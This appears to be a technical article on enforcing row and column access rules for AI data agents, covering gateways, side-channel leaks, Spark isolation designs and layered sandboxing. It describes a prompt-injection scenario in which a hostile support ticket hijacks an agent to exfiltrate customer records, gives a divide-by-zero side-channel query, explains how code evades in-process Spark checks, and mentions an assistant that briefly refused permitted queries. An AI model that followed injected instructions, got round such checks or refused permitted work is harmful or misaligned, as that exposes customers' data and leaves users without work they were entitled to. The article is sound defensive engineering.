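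The agent then writes a query that specifies the order number but not the customer. A function called `run_query` checks that the SQL is read-only, attaches the customer's identity to the database session, and submits the query. Lake Formation, AWS's permission service, holds the row filter `customer_id = :customer_id` and applies it regardless of how the agent wrote the SQL. A query that would scan more than a set limit, such as 100 MB, stops automatically.

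This division of work is sensible because a model that forgets to filter by customer can't cause a leak. But the row filter depends on `run_query` supplying the right identity. If a bug in that function attached another customer's number, Lake Formation would return that customer's orders. AWS illustrates the design with a worked scenario but reports no tests of attacks against it.

### An assistant with the application's privileges

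Many companies keep their access rules in application code, and an agent with SQL access can bypass all of them. Evil Martians' *Access control for AI agents on Rails* describes how this happened at a software consultancy. The consultancy's internal application, Solaris, has an assistant called Ocean that answers questions by writing SQL. Ocean's first version accepted any single `SELECT`, refused commands that change data, and returned at most 500 rows.

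When the company moved its peer reviews into Solaris, the chief executive asked whether Ocean could now reveal them. The developers tested this on demonstration data by asking Ocean directly for active reviews. Ocean returned the written feedback and scores, and added a column of reviewers' names that nobody had requested.

The request contained no prompt injection or other trick. Solaris's rules about who could read reviews were in its Ruby code, which Ocean's SQL bypassed by going straight to the database with the application's own privileges. The read-only setting prevented damage to the data but did not restrict who could read it.

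The developers considered several fixes. Building a separate tool for each kind of question would have removed the flexibility that made Ocean useful. Copying the rules into database views would have meant maintaining them twice. They could not use built-in row-level security because Solaris uses SQLite, which doesn't have it, and they did not want to rely on a query rewriter they had written themselves to protect their privacy.

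Each table's policy in the Ruby code now declares which rows and columns Ocean may read for the current user. Ocean can use SQL only on tables that everyone may read in full. A parser lists the tables in each SQL query, and Ocean's software rejects the query if any of them is restricted. For restricted tables, Ocean must use a more limited function that applies the policy and accepts only exact-match filters, simple sorting and a row limit.

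A question that mixes the two kinds of data now takes more steps. To find projects that an employee shared with the people she has to review, Ocean first gets her review assignments through the limited function. It then uses the returned identifiers in SQL queries on the public project tables. When the developers repeated their original test, Ocean returned two assignments and none of the feedback or scores.

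The repair parses queries with PostgreSQL's grammar although the database is SQLite, so the developers restrict Ocean to SQL that both interpret in the same way. Ocean can't access tables without a declaration, which protects new tables. But a declaration that lists no columns covers all of them, so if someone adds a sensitive column to a public table declared this way, Ocean can read it immediately.

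The repair also made Ocean too cautious for a while. When asked for "all reviews in the company happening now", it replied that it had no tool for that. The developers changed the prompt to explain that "all" means every row the user is allowed to see. The prompt affected only how helpful Ocean was, since the access rules stayed the same.

### Whose permissions should count

Evil Martians suggest asking whose permissions apply when an assistant runs a query. At many companies, they are those of a shared service account, a single database login that an application uses for everyone.

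Row rules cannot separate users who share a database account, even when the engine enforces the rules perfectly. If every query arrives through the account `analytics_app`, then `USER` in the Oracle condition `owner = USER` has the same value for Ana, the finance director and an intern, so the database cannot give them different rows. In practice, an administrator will grant the account all the access that any of them needs, and Ana's agent can then read all 1,000 orders. The database's log also attributes every query to `analytics_app`, so it does not show which of them the query was for.

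The company could give each employee a database login. More often, trusted software keeps the shared login but records the real user in the database session before each query, as AWS does with the customer's identity. The row rule then refers to that value, which the agent's SQL must not be able to change. In SQL Server, an application can make the value read-only for the rest of the session, and MSSQLTips' *Beware of Side-Channel Attacks in Row-Level Security in SQL Server 2016* shows the error produced by a later attempt to change it. Applications also often reuse open connections, and each time they do, the software has to replace the previous user's identity.

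The system still has to decide which identity to record. If only Ana's permissions count, the agent can read everything she can, including tables that have nothing to do with refunds, and so can whoever wrote the hostile support ticket. If only the agent's permissions count, the agent becomes another shared service account, and an intern who uses the finance team's agent gets the finance team's data.

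The safest default is to return only rows that both the user's and the agent's rules allow, and to apply the stricter mask to each column. Suppose the finance director may read all 1,000 orders, but the company has approved the refund agent only for US data. If she queries the orders through that agent, she gets only the 400 US orders. She may find this annoying, and someone has to maintain two sets of rules, but a careless user or a hijacked agent can get only data that both the user and the agent are allowed to see.

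Some requests involve more than two parties. In AWS's scenario, a service representative's token determines which tools the agent can use, while the customer's identity determines which rows the query returns. AWS also issues a narrower token for each tool, with a field recording that an agent is acting for someone else.

### Rules inside the model

Access control would be simpler if the model wrote only queries that the rules permit. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. They added four roles to each database in Spider and BIRD, two collections of database questions paired with SQL answers. The first role could read everything, and the others had access to fewer tables or columns. The model had to write the SQL if the role allowed it and refuse otherwise.

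The researchers compared three designs. In the first, one model read the policy and the question, and handled both the SQL and the policy check. In the second, one model wrote the SQL and another checked it against the policy. In the third, they trained small models on examples of permitted and forbidden requests.

The F1 score for refusals combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused, and a perfect score is 1. On Spider, adding a checker raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.88 without worked examples in the prompt, and Mistral-7B's from 0.60 to 0.87. Training worked better, bringing Mistral-7B to 0.93. But the trained model scored only 0.66 on BIRD, which it had not trained on and which has more complicated databases and policies.

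Long policies caused the most trouble. The figures below show how often each design allowed a request that it should have refused, on BIRD.

| Design | Short policies (about 2,700 characters) | Medium (about 8,000) | Long (about 22,700) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, with examples | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| Writer and checker | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Trained model | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Some errors were odd. Smaller models occasionally wrote "Access Denied" and then carried on to produce the forbidden query anyway.

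These models were small or are now dated, and the latest ones would probably score higher. But nobody in the study was trying to trick them, so an attacker could also make the results worse. More importantly, Klisura and colleagues used an ordinary program to decide which answers were correct. It compared the tables and columns needed for each question with the role's permissions. A company can put a program like that in front of its database and get the right answer every time for rules of this kind.

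In *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (July 2026), Miyamoto, Xin and Yamana enforce access rules while the model writes a query, so the model doesn't decide what is allowed. Their rules are also more precise because they consider how the query uses each column. Public columns can appear anywhere in a query, and hidden columns can't appear at all. A condition-only column can appear in filters and joins but not in the output. An aggregate-only column can appear only inside a count, sum or average, so `AVG(salary)` is allowed but a list of salaries is not.

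A language model writes a query one token at a time, scoring every possible next token. The PCC-SQL system tracks which part of the query the model has reached. When the next token would begin or continue a column name, PCC-SQL sets the score of each forbidden column to minus infinity, so the model cannot choose it. For example, the model can write `salary` inside `AVG()` but not directly after `SELECT`. If no column is permitted at that point, PCC-SQL ends the attempt with a refusal.

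Across three open models and three sets of questions, PCC-SQL produced no query that broke the column rules. With ordinary prompting on the Spider questions, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B broke them in 30.7% of cases and the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 in 20.4%. Checking each query and asking for another attempt, up to three times, cut the rate for Opus to 0.5%. PCC-SQL needed only one attempt and used at most about 10% more tokens than ordinary prompting.

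It also refused less often than one might expect. With the 7B Qwen model, 88.7% of the Spider questions led to a query that followed the rules and ran. Such a query may still give the wrong answer. When Miyamoto and colleagues checked the results for permitted questions with the 32B Qwen model, 48.2% were right on Spider and 18.2% on BIRD.

PCC-SQL needs direct access to the model's token scores, so the researchers could not use it with the Claude models they reached through an API. It also supports only basic SQL, without features that analysts often use, such as window functions, which calculate running totals and rankings.

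Ana's agent writes Python, and a Python script can assemble a query from pieces of text while it runs. A malicious library can also send a query that no model wrote. So a gateway or engine still has to check each query that arrives, although rules inside the model can reduce the number of rejected queries.

### Learning about rows that never come back

Even a correctly filtered query can reveal hidden data. Suppose Ana's hijacked script wants to know whether Yara Singh, an EU customer, has placed an order. It sends this:

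```sql
SELECT product FROM orders
WHERE 1 / (CASE WHEN region = 'EU'
                 AND customer = 'Yara Singh'
            THEN 0 ELSE 1 END) = 1;
```

The gateway adds the US filter as usual, but the planner may test the script's condition before the US filter. If Yara Singh's order exists, the engine then divides by zero and the query fails. The script receives no rows, but the error reveals that the order exists. By adding a test such as `amount > 500` and halving the range each time, the script could find the order's amount in ten queries if it is a whole number from 1 to 1,024.

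The planner can reorder conditions because, without errors or side effects, the order doesn't change the result. It picks the order it estimates will take the least computation. EnterpriseDB's *How do PostgreSQL security_barrier views work?* shows a plan in which PostgreSQL ran a user's own function on every row before applying the filter, because it estimated that the function would take less computation. A malicious function could have copied the hidden rows. Kabra, Ramamurthy and Sudarshan (2006) had already identified user-written functions and error messages as sources of leaks, and proposed ways to generate only safe plans.

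Microsoft gave a similar warning about SQL Server, as InfoQ's *SQL Server Row Level Security* (2015) reported. A query that divides by a colleague's salary minus 100,000 produces an error if the salary is exactly $100,000. MSSQLTips later found that this query no longer failed in the 2016 release, because the engine removed the forbidden rows before dividing. That result is reassuring for this query, but it doesn't establish that every plan for every query applies the filter first. Redgate still lists errors and timing among the ways to attack SQL Server's row rules.

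The query plan can also leak information about the access rule. Most databases have an `EXPLAIN` command that shows how the engine plans to run a query. *Membrane* (Paduroiu, Wi and colleagues, 2024), which describes AWS's access control for the data-processing engine Apache Spark, gives an example in which a user can see only employees born before 2006. She joins the employee table to a table of her own on the date of birth. To save work, the optimiser also discards rows dated 2006 or later from her table, and the plan displays this new condition, which reveals the rule to her. This may be harmless when the rule is `region = 'US'`, but not when it excludes customers under investigation.

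### A barrier that only safe conditions can cross

The defence is to prevent the planner from mixing the user's conditions with the security filter. PostgreSQL does this with a setting called a security barrier, which makes the engine apply the security filter first and pass only the permitted rows to the rest of the query. In the Yara Singh example, the engine discards all 600 EU rows before it does the division, so there is no error.

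A strict barrier can make a query very slow. Ana's query covers orders since October, and the engine would normally use that date to skip older data. With the barrier, it would have to read all the US orders and check the dates afterwards. On a table with a billion rows, that could make the query unusable.

Databases therefore let some conditions cross the barrier. PostgreSQL allows this for conditions that use only functions marked `LEAKPROOF`, which reveal nothing about their inputs except through their results. Many simple equality tests qualify, but division does not, because the error it raises when dividing by zero reveals an input. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, the engine must sometimes reject the fastest plan to preserve security, so the barrier is not the default for views.

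Membrane follows a similar rule for Spark. A condition stays above the barrier if it might cause an error for certain values, could record its inputs somewhere the user can read, or contains the user's own code. Other conditions can move below. If Ana's script combines the date condition with the division, Membrane splits them, so the engine applies the date condition early and performs the division only on permitted rows. Membrane also removes the security filter from the plans that users see and stops the optimiser from deriving new conditions from that filter.

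Index lookups in both PostgreSQL and SQL Server can still leak hidden values through query timing. The engine may find a customer's row in an index and only then discard it because of the filter, which takes slightly longer than finding nothing. A script can detect the difference by running the same query thousands of times and averaging the results. Paduroiu and colleagues consider timing attacks difficult or even impossible to prevent, and an older edition of PostgreSQL's manual describes the barrier as secure only in a "limited sense".

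A gateway can at least make such attacks slower and easier to notice by limiting how many queries a session may run. Redgate recommends looking for bursts of errors and unusual patterns of queries. That may work less well for agents, which often produce several errors in a row while trying to get a legitimate query right.

### Two permitted totals and one private salary

Inference across queries requires only the answers, unlike side channels, which depend on how the engine works. It therefore works even if the database has no flaws.

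Stonebraker and Wong saw the problem in 1974. Their sample table has six employees:

| Name | Salary |
|---|---|
| Adams | 12,000 |
| Baker | 20,000 |
| Evans | 14,000 |
| Harding | 40,000 |
| Jones | 15,000 |
| Smith | 10,000 |

Suppose an analyst is allowed to see salary totals that cover at least three people, but not individual salaries. She asks for the total for everyone from Evans onwards in the alphabet, which is four people, and the database returns 79,000. She then asks for the total for everyone after Evans, which is three people, and it returns 65,000. Both queries follow the rule, but subtracting the second total from the first gives Evans's salary, 14,000.

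Stonebraker and Wong used a count and two averages, which have the same effect. Raising the minimum group size to 100 people would not help in a large company, because the analyst could compare a group of 101 with a group of 100.

Without a minimum, she needs only one query. `AVG(salary)` for employees named Evans satisfies PCC-SQL's aggregate-only rule if the name column is public. Miyamoto and colleagues state that their guarantee covers single queries, not inference from several.

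To catch the subtraction, a gateway would have to store every earlier query and work out what the answers reveal together. Stonebraker and Wong thought this too complex and looked for rules that don't depend on past queries. One was to allow totals only over a whole table. A user then can't single out Evans by choosing a group, but the total still changes when someone joins the company, so two queries a day apart could reveal the new employee's salary.

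Their other rule was to apply the row filter before computing any total, as the gateway does for Ana. She can subtract totals from one another as often as she likes and learn only about US orders, which she is already allowed to read. But she also can't get the company-wide refund rate from the database, even if nobody would mind her knowing that it is 7%.

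## Enforcing row and column rules when the user can run code

A row filter protects Ana's company only if her agent's code cannot read the rows before the filter removes them. This is easy to arrange with an ordinary database, because the code runs on one machine and the engine filters rows on another. But Apache Spark, which many companies use to process very large tables, accepts whole programs as well as SQL, and it normally runs them in the same process that applies the filter.

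### Why a row filter starts with the whole file

Companies that use Spark usually store their tables as files in the cloud. Suppose one file holds all 1,000 rows of `orders`. To find the 400 US rows, Spark has to read the region of every order and discard the other 600. Grund, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Databricks Lakeguard*, explain that this is hard to avoid because cloud storage grants access to whole files. Starburst, which sells a query engine, likewise says that no storage credential can limit its holder to a table's non-EU rows with the address column masked.

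A Spark job has a driver, which normally runs the user's program and Spark's planner in one process, and executors, which read the data and carry out the plan. Executors also run user-defined functions, which are pieces of the user's code that a query calls. These functions have access to the process that reads the files.

Code in that position can get around a row filter by reading the 600 EU rows from memory before Spark discards them, or by copying the storage credential and downloading the file itself. Paduroiu and colleagues also describe a program that finds the filter in the finished query plan, removes it and submits the modified plan.

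Apache Spark's *Security* page explains that Spark runs submitted code without trying to limit it, and that the project rejects reports calling this a vulnerability. The page also warns that loading a machine learning model can run code, so an agent could bring a hostile program into Spark without writing one.

This policy was reasonable when companies controlled access by cluster (a group of machines that work together). Anyone who could use the finance cluster could read the finance files. According to Grund and colleagues, companies that needed finer rules often made a separate copy of the data for each group of users, with the sensitive parts removed. The copies took up storage, went out of date, and made it harder to comply with privacy law, which applies to every copy.

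### Checks inside the same process

The easiest remedy is to leave the user's code where it is and add checks around it. Software can insert a security check into a program before it runs, a method called an inline reference monitor. On Spark, the check could intercept the function that opens a file and return a dataset with the filter already applied.

*The Queen's Guard* (Shaon, Rahaman and Kantarcioglu, 2023) showed that code in the same process can evade such checks. Spark records how it made each dataset, so a filtered dataset keeps an internal link to the unfiltered one it came from. Spark hides this link from ordinary programs, but Java has features that let programs reach the hidden parts of other objects. A program can therefore follow the link back to the unfiltered data without leaving a trace. Java's built-in security manager, which restricts what a program may do, blocks only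 some of these routes.

The researchers' defence has two layers. Before a job starts, a scanner examines its compiled code for suspicious operations, such as loading native libraries or posing as part of Spark. No scanner can recognise every malicious program, so the second layer guards the job as it runs. It checks that Spark's own files are unaltered, uses the security manager where that works, and adds a check just before any call that could follow the hidden link.

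On TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, the defence and the access rules together added about 4% to the running time on average. One query with several joins took 11 to 15% longer, and two simpler ones took 1 to 4% longer. On a separate set of 13 workloads, loading the inserted checks added a median of 4.8%, and verifying Spark's files added about another 4.3%.

There is less evidence on security. The scanner caught all 15 attacks in a test set, but the researchers had written those attacks themselves. It also flagged 21 of 247 ordinary programs from GitHub, often for harmless actions such as loading a database driver. An administrator can approve a program by its cryptographic fingerprint, which works well for a library that hundreds of jobs share, but an agent's script is new each time, so its fingerprint is never on the approved list. The scanner reads compiled Java and Scala programs,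 whereas Ana's agent writes Python.

Shaon and colleagues assume that the attacker is an employee who is afraid of getting caught, so they leave out attacks that run system commands or read files directly, because those are easier to detect. The stranger who wrote Ana's support ticket has much less to fear from detection, which may also come too late to stop the records from leaking.

Privacera sells a plugin that intercepts Spark commands to apply row and column rules. The company warns that malicious code can circumvent these rules, and tells administrators to make sure that only trusted code can run. Customers cannot meet that condition if they run agent-written scripts that nobody has read.

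### Membrane's two drivers

AWS's Membrane instead separates the user's code from the unfiltered data. It divides a Spark cluster into a user space, which runs Ana's code with her permissions, and a system space, which reads the protected files with credentials she cannot obtain. Each space has its own driver and can have its own executors.

Suppose Ana's agent writes a Spark program that reads the orders since October, uses a function to sort each refund reason into a category, and counts the results by product. The program starts on the user driver, which only plans the work. According to AWS's current documentation, this driver runs a reduced version of Spark that cannot start tasks, request executors, or read the company's storage or data catalogue.

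The user driver sends the plan over an encrypted connection to the system driver, which never runs user code. The system driver adds Ana's row filter and column mask. It also encrypts the agent's function, keeping only a description of its inputs and outputs, which is all the planner needs. Only the user executors have the key, so a system machine cannot run the function by accident.

Spark divides each job into stages. During a stage, the executors work separately on their own shares of the data, and between stages they exchange data over the network. Membrane labels each stage System if it reads and filters a protected table, or User if it contains user code. If a stage would do both, Membrane splits it in two and adds an exchange between the parts.

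In this job, system executors open the file, discard the 600 EU rows and mask the email addresses. They send the remaining rows to the user executors, which run the agent's function. If a malicious library takes over a user executor, it can access only rows that Ana may see anyway, and it has no credential for the file. Both spaces use containers, but AWS keeps them physically apart, for example by never placing a user container and a system container on the same host. Code that escapes from a user container is therefore still not on a machine that handles unfiltered data.

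None of this helps if the job can fetch the file another way. Every job on AWS runs under a role with its own permissions, and if that role can read the storage folder that holds `orders`, the script may be able to download the table without going through the system driver. AWS's sample role can read the script's folder and write logs, but it cannot read the files behind protected tables. For those files, Lake Formation issues temporary credentials that the role itself does not have.

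### What the separation costs

Paduroiu and colleagues measured Membrane's overhead with TPC-DS, another standard set of queries, on 3 TB of data. With no row filters, the full set took 5.2% longer on Membrane than on AWS's ordinary version of Spark. Communication between the two drivers added at most 2 seconds to each query. The rest of the overhead came from the extra access checks and grew with the amount of data the executors exchanged.

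The next test used a row filter on the largest table and the 70 queries that read that table. The queries on ordinary Spark included an equivalent condition, to isolate the overhead of the security boundary. When the filter kept 90% of the rows, Membrane took 5% or 6% longer than ordinary Spark, depending on which column the filter used.

Membrane added relatively more overhead when a filter kept only 10% of the rows. To keep query plans from revealing the access rule, Membrane does not let Spark use the row filter on one table to skip rows in another. Skipping those rows would save more work when the filter is strict, so preventing it adds more overhead.

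The added time also depends on where the user's function sits in the query. The team added a function that simply returned its input to six queries. Near the end of a query, the function added little time because Spark was already exchanging data between stages there, and Membrane could use the same exchange to move rows into the user space. When the function was right beside the scan, where Spark first reads the table, Membrane had to add an exchange. In one query, other conditions had already cut the data to 3.9 KiB, so the extra exchange added little time. Queries that had to move 5 to 6.5 GiB slowed down more.

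For most queries, Paduroiu and colleagues report an overhead of at most 50% when user code is mixed with SQL, and at most 15% without user code. One query ran faster than on ordinary Spark because moving its function away from the scan allowed an optimisation that the function had been blocking.

The agent avoids much of this delay if it filters and groups the orders with Spark's built-in operations before calling its own function. That isn't always possible. To count refunds by category, for example, it has to assign the categories before it counts.

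These figures measure time and don't include cost. In the tests with functions, Membrane had 20 system executors and 20 user executors, but no more than 20 worked at any moment. The speed comparison is therefore fair, but a customer with a fixed cluster of this kind would also pay for the idle half.

### Lakeguard's sandboxes beside the engine

Databricks, which sells a data platform built around Spark, also separates the user's code from the engine, but runs both on the same machines. Its system, Lakeguard, builds on Spark Connect, a protocol that Databricks contributed to the open-source Spark project.

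With Spark Connect, Ana's program runs in its own container and sends a Spark server a structured message listing the operations it needs: read `orders`, keep the rows since October, and count by product. The server turns the message into a plan, applies her permissions and sends back the result. Because the program and the planner no longer share a process, the program cannot edit the plan or search the planner's memory for credentials.

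User-defined functions are harder to separate because Spark has to call them while it processes the rows. When a query needs the agent's function, Lakeguard requests a sandbox from a cluster manager that is independent of Spark. The manager creates a container and relays all traffic between the container and the engine. The engine sends in batches of rows and collects the results. Network rules control what the function can contact, so a company can stop it from uploading the rows it receives.

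A single query may also call functions by several people, because companies can share functions through Unity Catalog, Databricks' catalogue of data and permissions. Lakeguard groups functions by owner into trust domains and runs each domain in a separate sandbox. If Ana's query combines the agent's function with a colleague's currency converter, this separation prevents the agent's code from inspecting the converter. Functions with the same owner can share a sandbox, which saves time.

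Grund and colleagues timed two Python functions with and without this isolation. A function that only added two numbers took about 10% longer in the sandbox, and most of that time went to moving rows in and out. A function that computed a cryptographic hash 100 times for each row spent more of its time calculating and took 3.4 to 4.8% longer. Calling ten functions instead of one made little difference because Lakeguard ran them together.

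Starting the sandbox took up to about 2 seconds, but only for the first Python function in a session. An analyst who works in one session all morning would hardly notice the delay, but an agent that opens a new session for every question could face it each time. The test was small, running on three cloud machines, and like the Membrane evaluation it included no attempt to break the isolation.

Lakeguard also allows exceptions for libraries that have to run inside the Spark engine. Administrators can install them there if those responsible for both the workspace and the cluster agree. A library installed this way can read whatever the engine reads, so companies should not let the agent make that decision, even if it may install any package in its own sandbox.

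### When the code needs the whole machine

Some jobs are unsuited to such a sandbox. For example, training a model on graphics processors (GPUs) may require direct access to memory, device drivers and the network. For these jobs, Databricks offers dedicated machines where the user's code runs alongside Spark with full privileges. That code could easily bypass a row filter on the same machine, so Databricks filters the data elsewhere.

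Suppose Ana's agent uses a dedicated machine to train a model that predicts refunds, and its program requests the amounts of all orders since October. Spark on that machine looks up `orders` in Unity Catalog. The catalogue checks which user the request is for and what type of machine sent it. It returns basic information about the table, withholds the row filter, and marks the table as one this machine may not process itself.

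Spark then replaces the table in its plan with a request to Databricks' serverless service, a pool of machines on which Lakeguard isolates all user code. The service looks up Ana's filter, applies it and returns only US orders. The dedicated machine never receives the unfiltered file or a credential to open it, so taking full control of it does not help an attacker see the EU rows.

The remote service can also do part of the calculation. If the agent needs only the number of refunds per product, the service can filter and count the orders, then return a few totals instead of hundreds of rows. When Grund and colleagues wrote their paper, the comparable filtering service in AWS Lake Formation supported only simple reads.

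Paduroiu and colleagues object to separate filtering services because customers pay for extra machines and the engine can no longer optimise the query as a whole. Passing part of the calculation to the service partly solves the optimisation problem, but customers still pay for the serverless machines that do the filtering, according to Databricks' *Fine-grained access control on dedicated compute*.

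According to the documentation, the service writes the filtered results to temporary files in the workspace's internal storage. Databricks marks these files for deletion after 24 hours and permanently removes them after another 24. A copy of the rows Ana was allowed to see may remain for up to two days after her query, so access to that storage needs its own restrictions.

### Virtual machines or containers

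AWS and Databricks disagree about how strong the barrier between user code and unfiltered data must be. Paduroiu and colleagues believe that only a virtual machine is strong enough, but that putting one around each function would slow queries because rows would have to cross the boundary. Membrane therefore isolates whole stages instead of individual functions and keeps the two sets of containers on separate hosts.

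Databricks relies on containers on the same host as the engine. Firecracker's small virtual machines were not practical for Databricks because they need direct access to physical hardware, and its clusters run on ordinary cloud virtual machines.

| Design | Where Spark filters the rows | Where the agent's function runs | What code could reach if it escaped its container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | System executors | User executors on separate hosts | A host that handles no unfiltered data |
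| Lakeguard on shared machines | The engine on the same host | A container beside the engine | The engine's unfiltered rows and credentials |
| Lakeguard's remote filtering | The serverless service | The dedicated machine, with full privileges | No escape needed, but only filtered rows are there |

On security alone, AWS seems to have the better argument, because code that escapes its container does more damage when the engine is on the same host. Using gVisor, which Grund and colleagues mention as an example of isolation technology, would make such an escape less likely.

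Databricks mainly criticizes Membrane for wasting capacity. Membrane's two spaces can never share a machine, because data left behind by one might be exposed to the other. Each space therefore needs its own capacity, and part of the cluster may sit idle when work moves between them. AWS's documentation partly supports this criticism. It recommends twice as many drivers for jobs with Lake Formation rules and warns that a job can get stuck if one type of executor takes all the available capacity.

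Grund and colleagues also point out that several users cannot share a Membrane cluster, while many users with different permissions can share a Lakeguard cluster. Sharing matters more to a team of analysts who keep a cluster running all day than to a company that already gives every agent task a separate environment. Even for that company, though, starting two drivers for each short question could become expensive.

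AWS had rejected Spark Connect partly because, as of Spark 3.5, it did not support user-defined data types or RDDs, an older and more flexible way of writing Spark programs. Spark Connect also had no way to isolate functions, so Databricks had to build one separately. AWS has since moved closer to Databricks's position. AWS's *Considerations and limitations* says that jobs with Lake Formation rules can use Spark Connect from release 7.14.0, with one client per session. It also says that RDDs are unsupported and that AWS blocks custom data types and any function that involves custom classes. AWS's current product therefore lacks some of the flexibility that AWS had criticized Spark Connect for lacking.

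Both papers come from companies describing their own products, and nobody has published an independent comparison. The papers' percentages can't be compared directly, because Membrane's cover complete queries on 3 TB of data, while Lakeguard's come from two small functions, one of which the team chose to show the worst case.

Both teams also had human users in mind. The boundary works the same way whoever wrote the code, but agents may open more sessions, make more failed attempts and use packages that nobody has vetted. Databricks' Sandbox, a preview feature, runs code written by users or AI models in an isolated environment. Each sandbox keeps its home directory when someone stops and restarts it. If an agent saves customer records there during one task, they may still be there for the next, even if the company has since tightened the row filter.

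### Engines that the platform does not control

The company may also want to read `orders` with an engine outside the platform, such as open-source Spark on its own servers. Catalogues commonly handle this through credential vending. After checking that Ana may read the table, the catalogue gives her engine a temporary key to the files. The key opens whole files, so credential vending cannot enforce a row filter or a column mask.

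According to its documentation, Databricks for a time did not allow outside engines to use its catalogue interfaces to read tables with row filters or column masks. This restriction was safe, but it gave companies a reason to make unprotected copies.

In *Introducing Cross-Engine ABAC* (2026), Jiang, Reid and Leon announced a different approach, which is still in beta. Under attribute-based access control (ABAC), rules depend on properties such as a user's region or a column's sensitivity. The outside engine sends Unity Catalog a request to scan the table. The catalogue evaluates the user's permissions, and a serverless service filters and masks the data. The catalogue then returns a plan that points the engine only to the filtered results. The engine uses these to finish the query and needs no access rules of its own.

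Snowflake, another data platform, divides the work similarly for Spark. Its *Extend Unified Governance Across the Iceberg Ecosystem with Horizon Catalog* (2026) describes a connector that lets Spark read unprotected tables directly and sends requests for protected ones through Snowflake's engine. A single query can use both kinds of table.

Filtering everything centrally adds delay and makes each query depend on another service. *Unifying governance across engines and catalogs in the Open Lakehouse*, by Weeks, Blue and Tserakhau, describes an alternative for engines that the catalogue can trust. Apache Iceberg, an open table format, has adopted a standard way for a catalogue to specify which rows and columns an engine must hide from a particular user. The engine then reads the original files and applies those restrictions itself.

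The standard covers simple row conditions, such as comparisons, and nine ways of handling a column. It cannot express a rule that depends on another table, such as one that looks up Ana's current region in the staff directory, unless the catalogue can first reduce the answer to a simple condition. It also does not specify how a catalogue establishes that an engine can be trusted, and the engine's own claim is not enough.

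Weeks and colleagues consider Spark and DuckDB (a small database engine that can run inside a script) untrusted whenever users control the machine running them. A securely configured server running Trino, an engine that itself applies row filters and masks, can qualify as trusted. By this test, DuckDB is untrusted inside an agent's sandbox, however well the company has locked the sandbox down, because the sandbox protects what is outside it and DuckDB runs inside with the agent's script.

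Writing to tables protected by these rules is still awkward. Databricks' *Cross-engine attribute-based access controls (ABAC)* says that outside engines can only read them. To let an engine write, an administrator must exempt its account from the policy, so an agent that only needed to correct a few US orders could gain access to all 1,000 orders. Making such changes inside the platform would be safer. AWS (2025) extended Lake Formation's row and column rules from reads to writes in Spark jobs, and Databricks now supports some changes to protected tables from its dedicated machines.

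The login needs as much care as the filter. In Databricks' sample setup for outside engines, Spark's settings contain the secret the engine uses to log in, and a script in the same process could read it. The filter still applies to anyone who steals the secret. But the secret belongs to an application account rather than to Ana, so if several employees' agents share it, the catalogue cannot give them different rows.

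## How sandbox and query controls cover each other's gaps

A row filter limits which rows Ana's script receives, but it has no effect after the engine returns them. The sandbox then restricts what the script can do with those rows, though it treats EU and US orders the same.

### One attack under four set-ups

Suppose the instruction hidden in the support ticket works, and Ana's script tries to send every customer record it can get to an outside address. If the company has no query rules, the script reads the data through a service account with access to the whole `orders` table. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Data Agents Under Attack* that many data agents use such an account. They tested six systems, including two commercial cloud services, and could exploit an overly broad database connection in at least three.

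The sandbox in this example allows connections only to the data source and the ticket system, and the ticket system accepts only reads. The sandbox contains no copy of the table. The query rules give Ana the 400 US rows with email addresses masked.

| Set-up | What the script receives | What it can send to the outside address | What Ana can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | 1,000 rows with emails | All of them | All of them |
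| Query rules only | 400 rows, emails masked | Those 400 rows | Those 400 rows |
| Sandbox only | 1,000 rows with emails | Nothing | All of them, including 600 rows she may not see |
| Both | 400 rows, emails masked | Nothing | The refund rates, or at most those 400 rows |

The result for query rules alone is a best case, because it holds only if the script goes through the gateway. A script without a sandbox can search the server for the service account's password and connect to the warehouse directly. It can then send out all 1,000 rows, as if the company had no query rules.

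The result for the sandbox alone is also a best case, because it assumes that no data will leave through a permitted destination, and files left Claude Cowork that way. If the sandbox has a gap like that, the query rules determine whether 400 rows leak without email addresses or 1,000 rows leak with them.

### What can still get out

Even with both controls in place, the script's answer can carry data out of the sandbox. If the script prints all 400 rows, they enter the model's context, which for most companies means sending them to an outside provider. Podala Narasimha lists this among the risks that remain in his Kubernetes design, because the agent needs a connection to its model. He relies on contracts with the provider and on keeping sensitive data out of the context.

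A cap on output length would also help. Refund rates for 20 products fit in about a thousand characters, and a cap near that size would leave little room for customer records. But a script could still leak a few records in each run.

Approved services remain open too, since even a read-only request to the ticket system can carry some data in its address.

Neither control prevents misuse of access that the company has granted. Ana may read the US orders, so she can ask for a list of them and take it to her next employer. An attacker who logs in as Ana can do the same. The hostile ticket could also cause the model to give a wrong answer, such as attributing the refunds to the wrong product. Podala Narasimha notes that a hijacked agent can still write misleading summaries and that only careful human review will catch them.

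### Making the gateway the only route

According to Rose and colleagues, zero trust requires that a company's resources be reachable only through a policy enforcement point, and some resources may not even be discoverable without one.

For the `orders` table, the sandbox should be able to reach the data only through the gateway, and the warehouse should accept agents' connections only from the gateway. If the company restricts only the sandbox, a colleague who has the database password can still run the same agent on a laptop and query the table directly. If it restricts only the warehouse, an agent's script may find last month's export of the table on a shared drive.

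The files behind the table need the same protection. Databricks' *Unified Security for Data and AI* warns customers never to give users or applications storage-level access to the tables its catalogue manages, because this bypasses the security controls. Lakeguard and Membrane keep the storage credential away from user code for the same reason. A company also has to check backups, replica databases and dashboards that have their own logins.

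New ways to run an agent can open routes that existing policies don't cover. When GitHub (2026) extended its central policy settings to two more versions of its Copilot assistant, it described any client outside the policy as a gap.

Podala Narasimha's design adds a second check behind the gateway. The server that controls the cluster repeats some of the gateway's rules, so they still apply if an agent uses a stolen token to bypass the gateway. A database engine can likewise repeat Ana's US filter, but the company then has to keep two copies of the rule consistent.

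### An identity the script cannot choose

The gateway can apply Ana's rules only if it can verify that a query comes from her run. For example, the software that starts the sandbox can create a signed, short-lived token that names Ana, the agent, the task and the run. A proxy outside the sandbox attaches the token to each query, so the script never handles the token. The gateway checks the signature and the expiry time, then applies the rules for both Ana and the agent.

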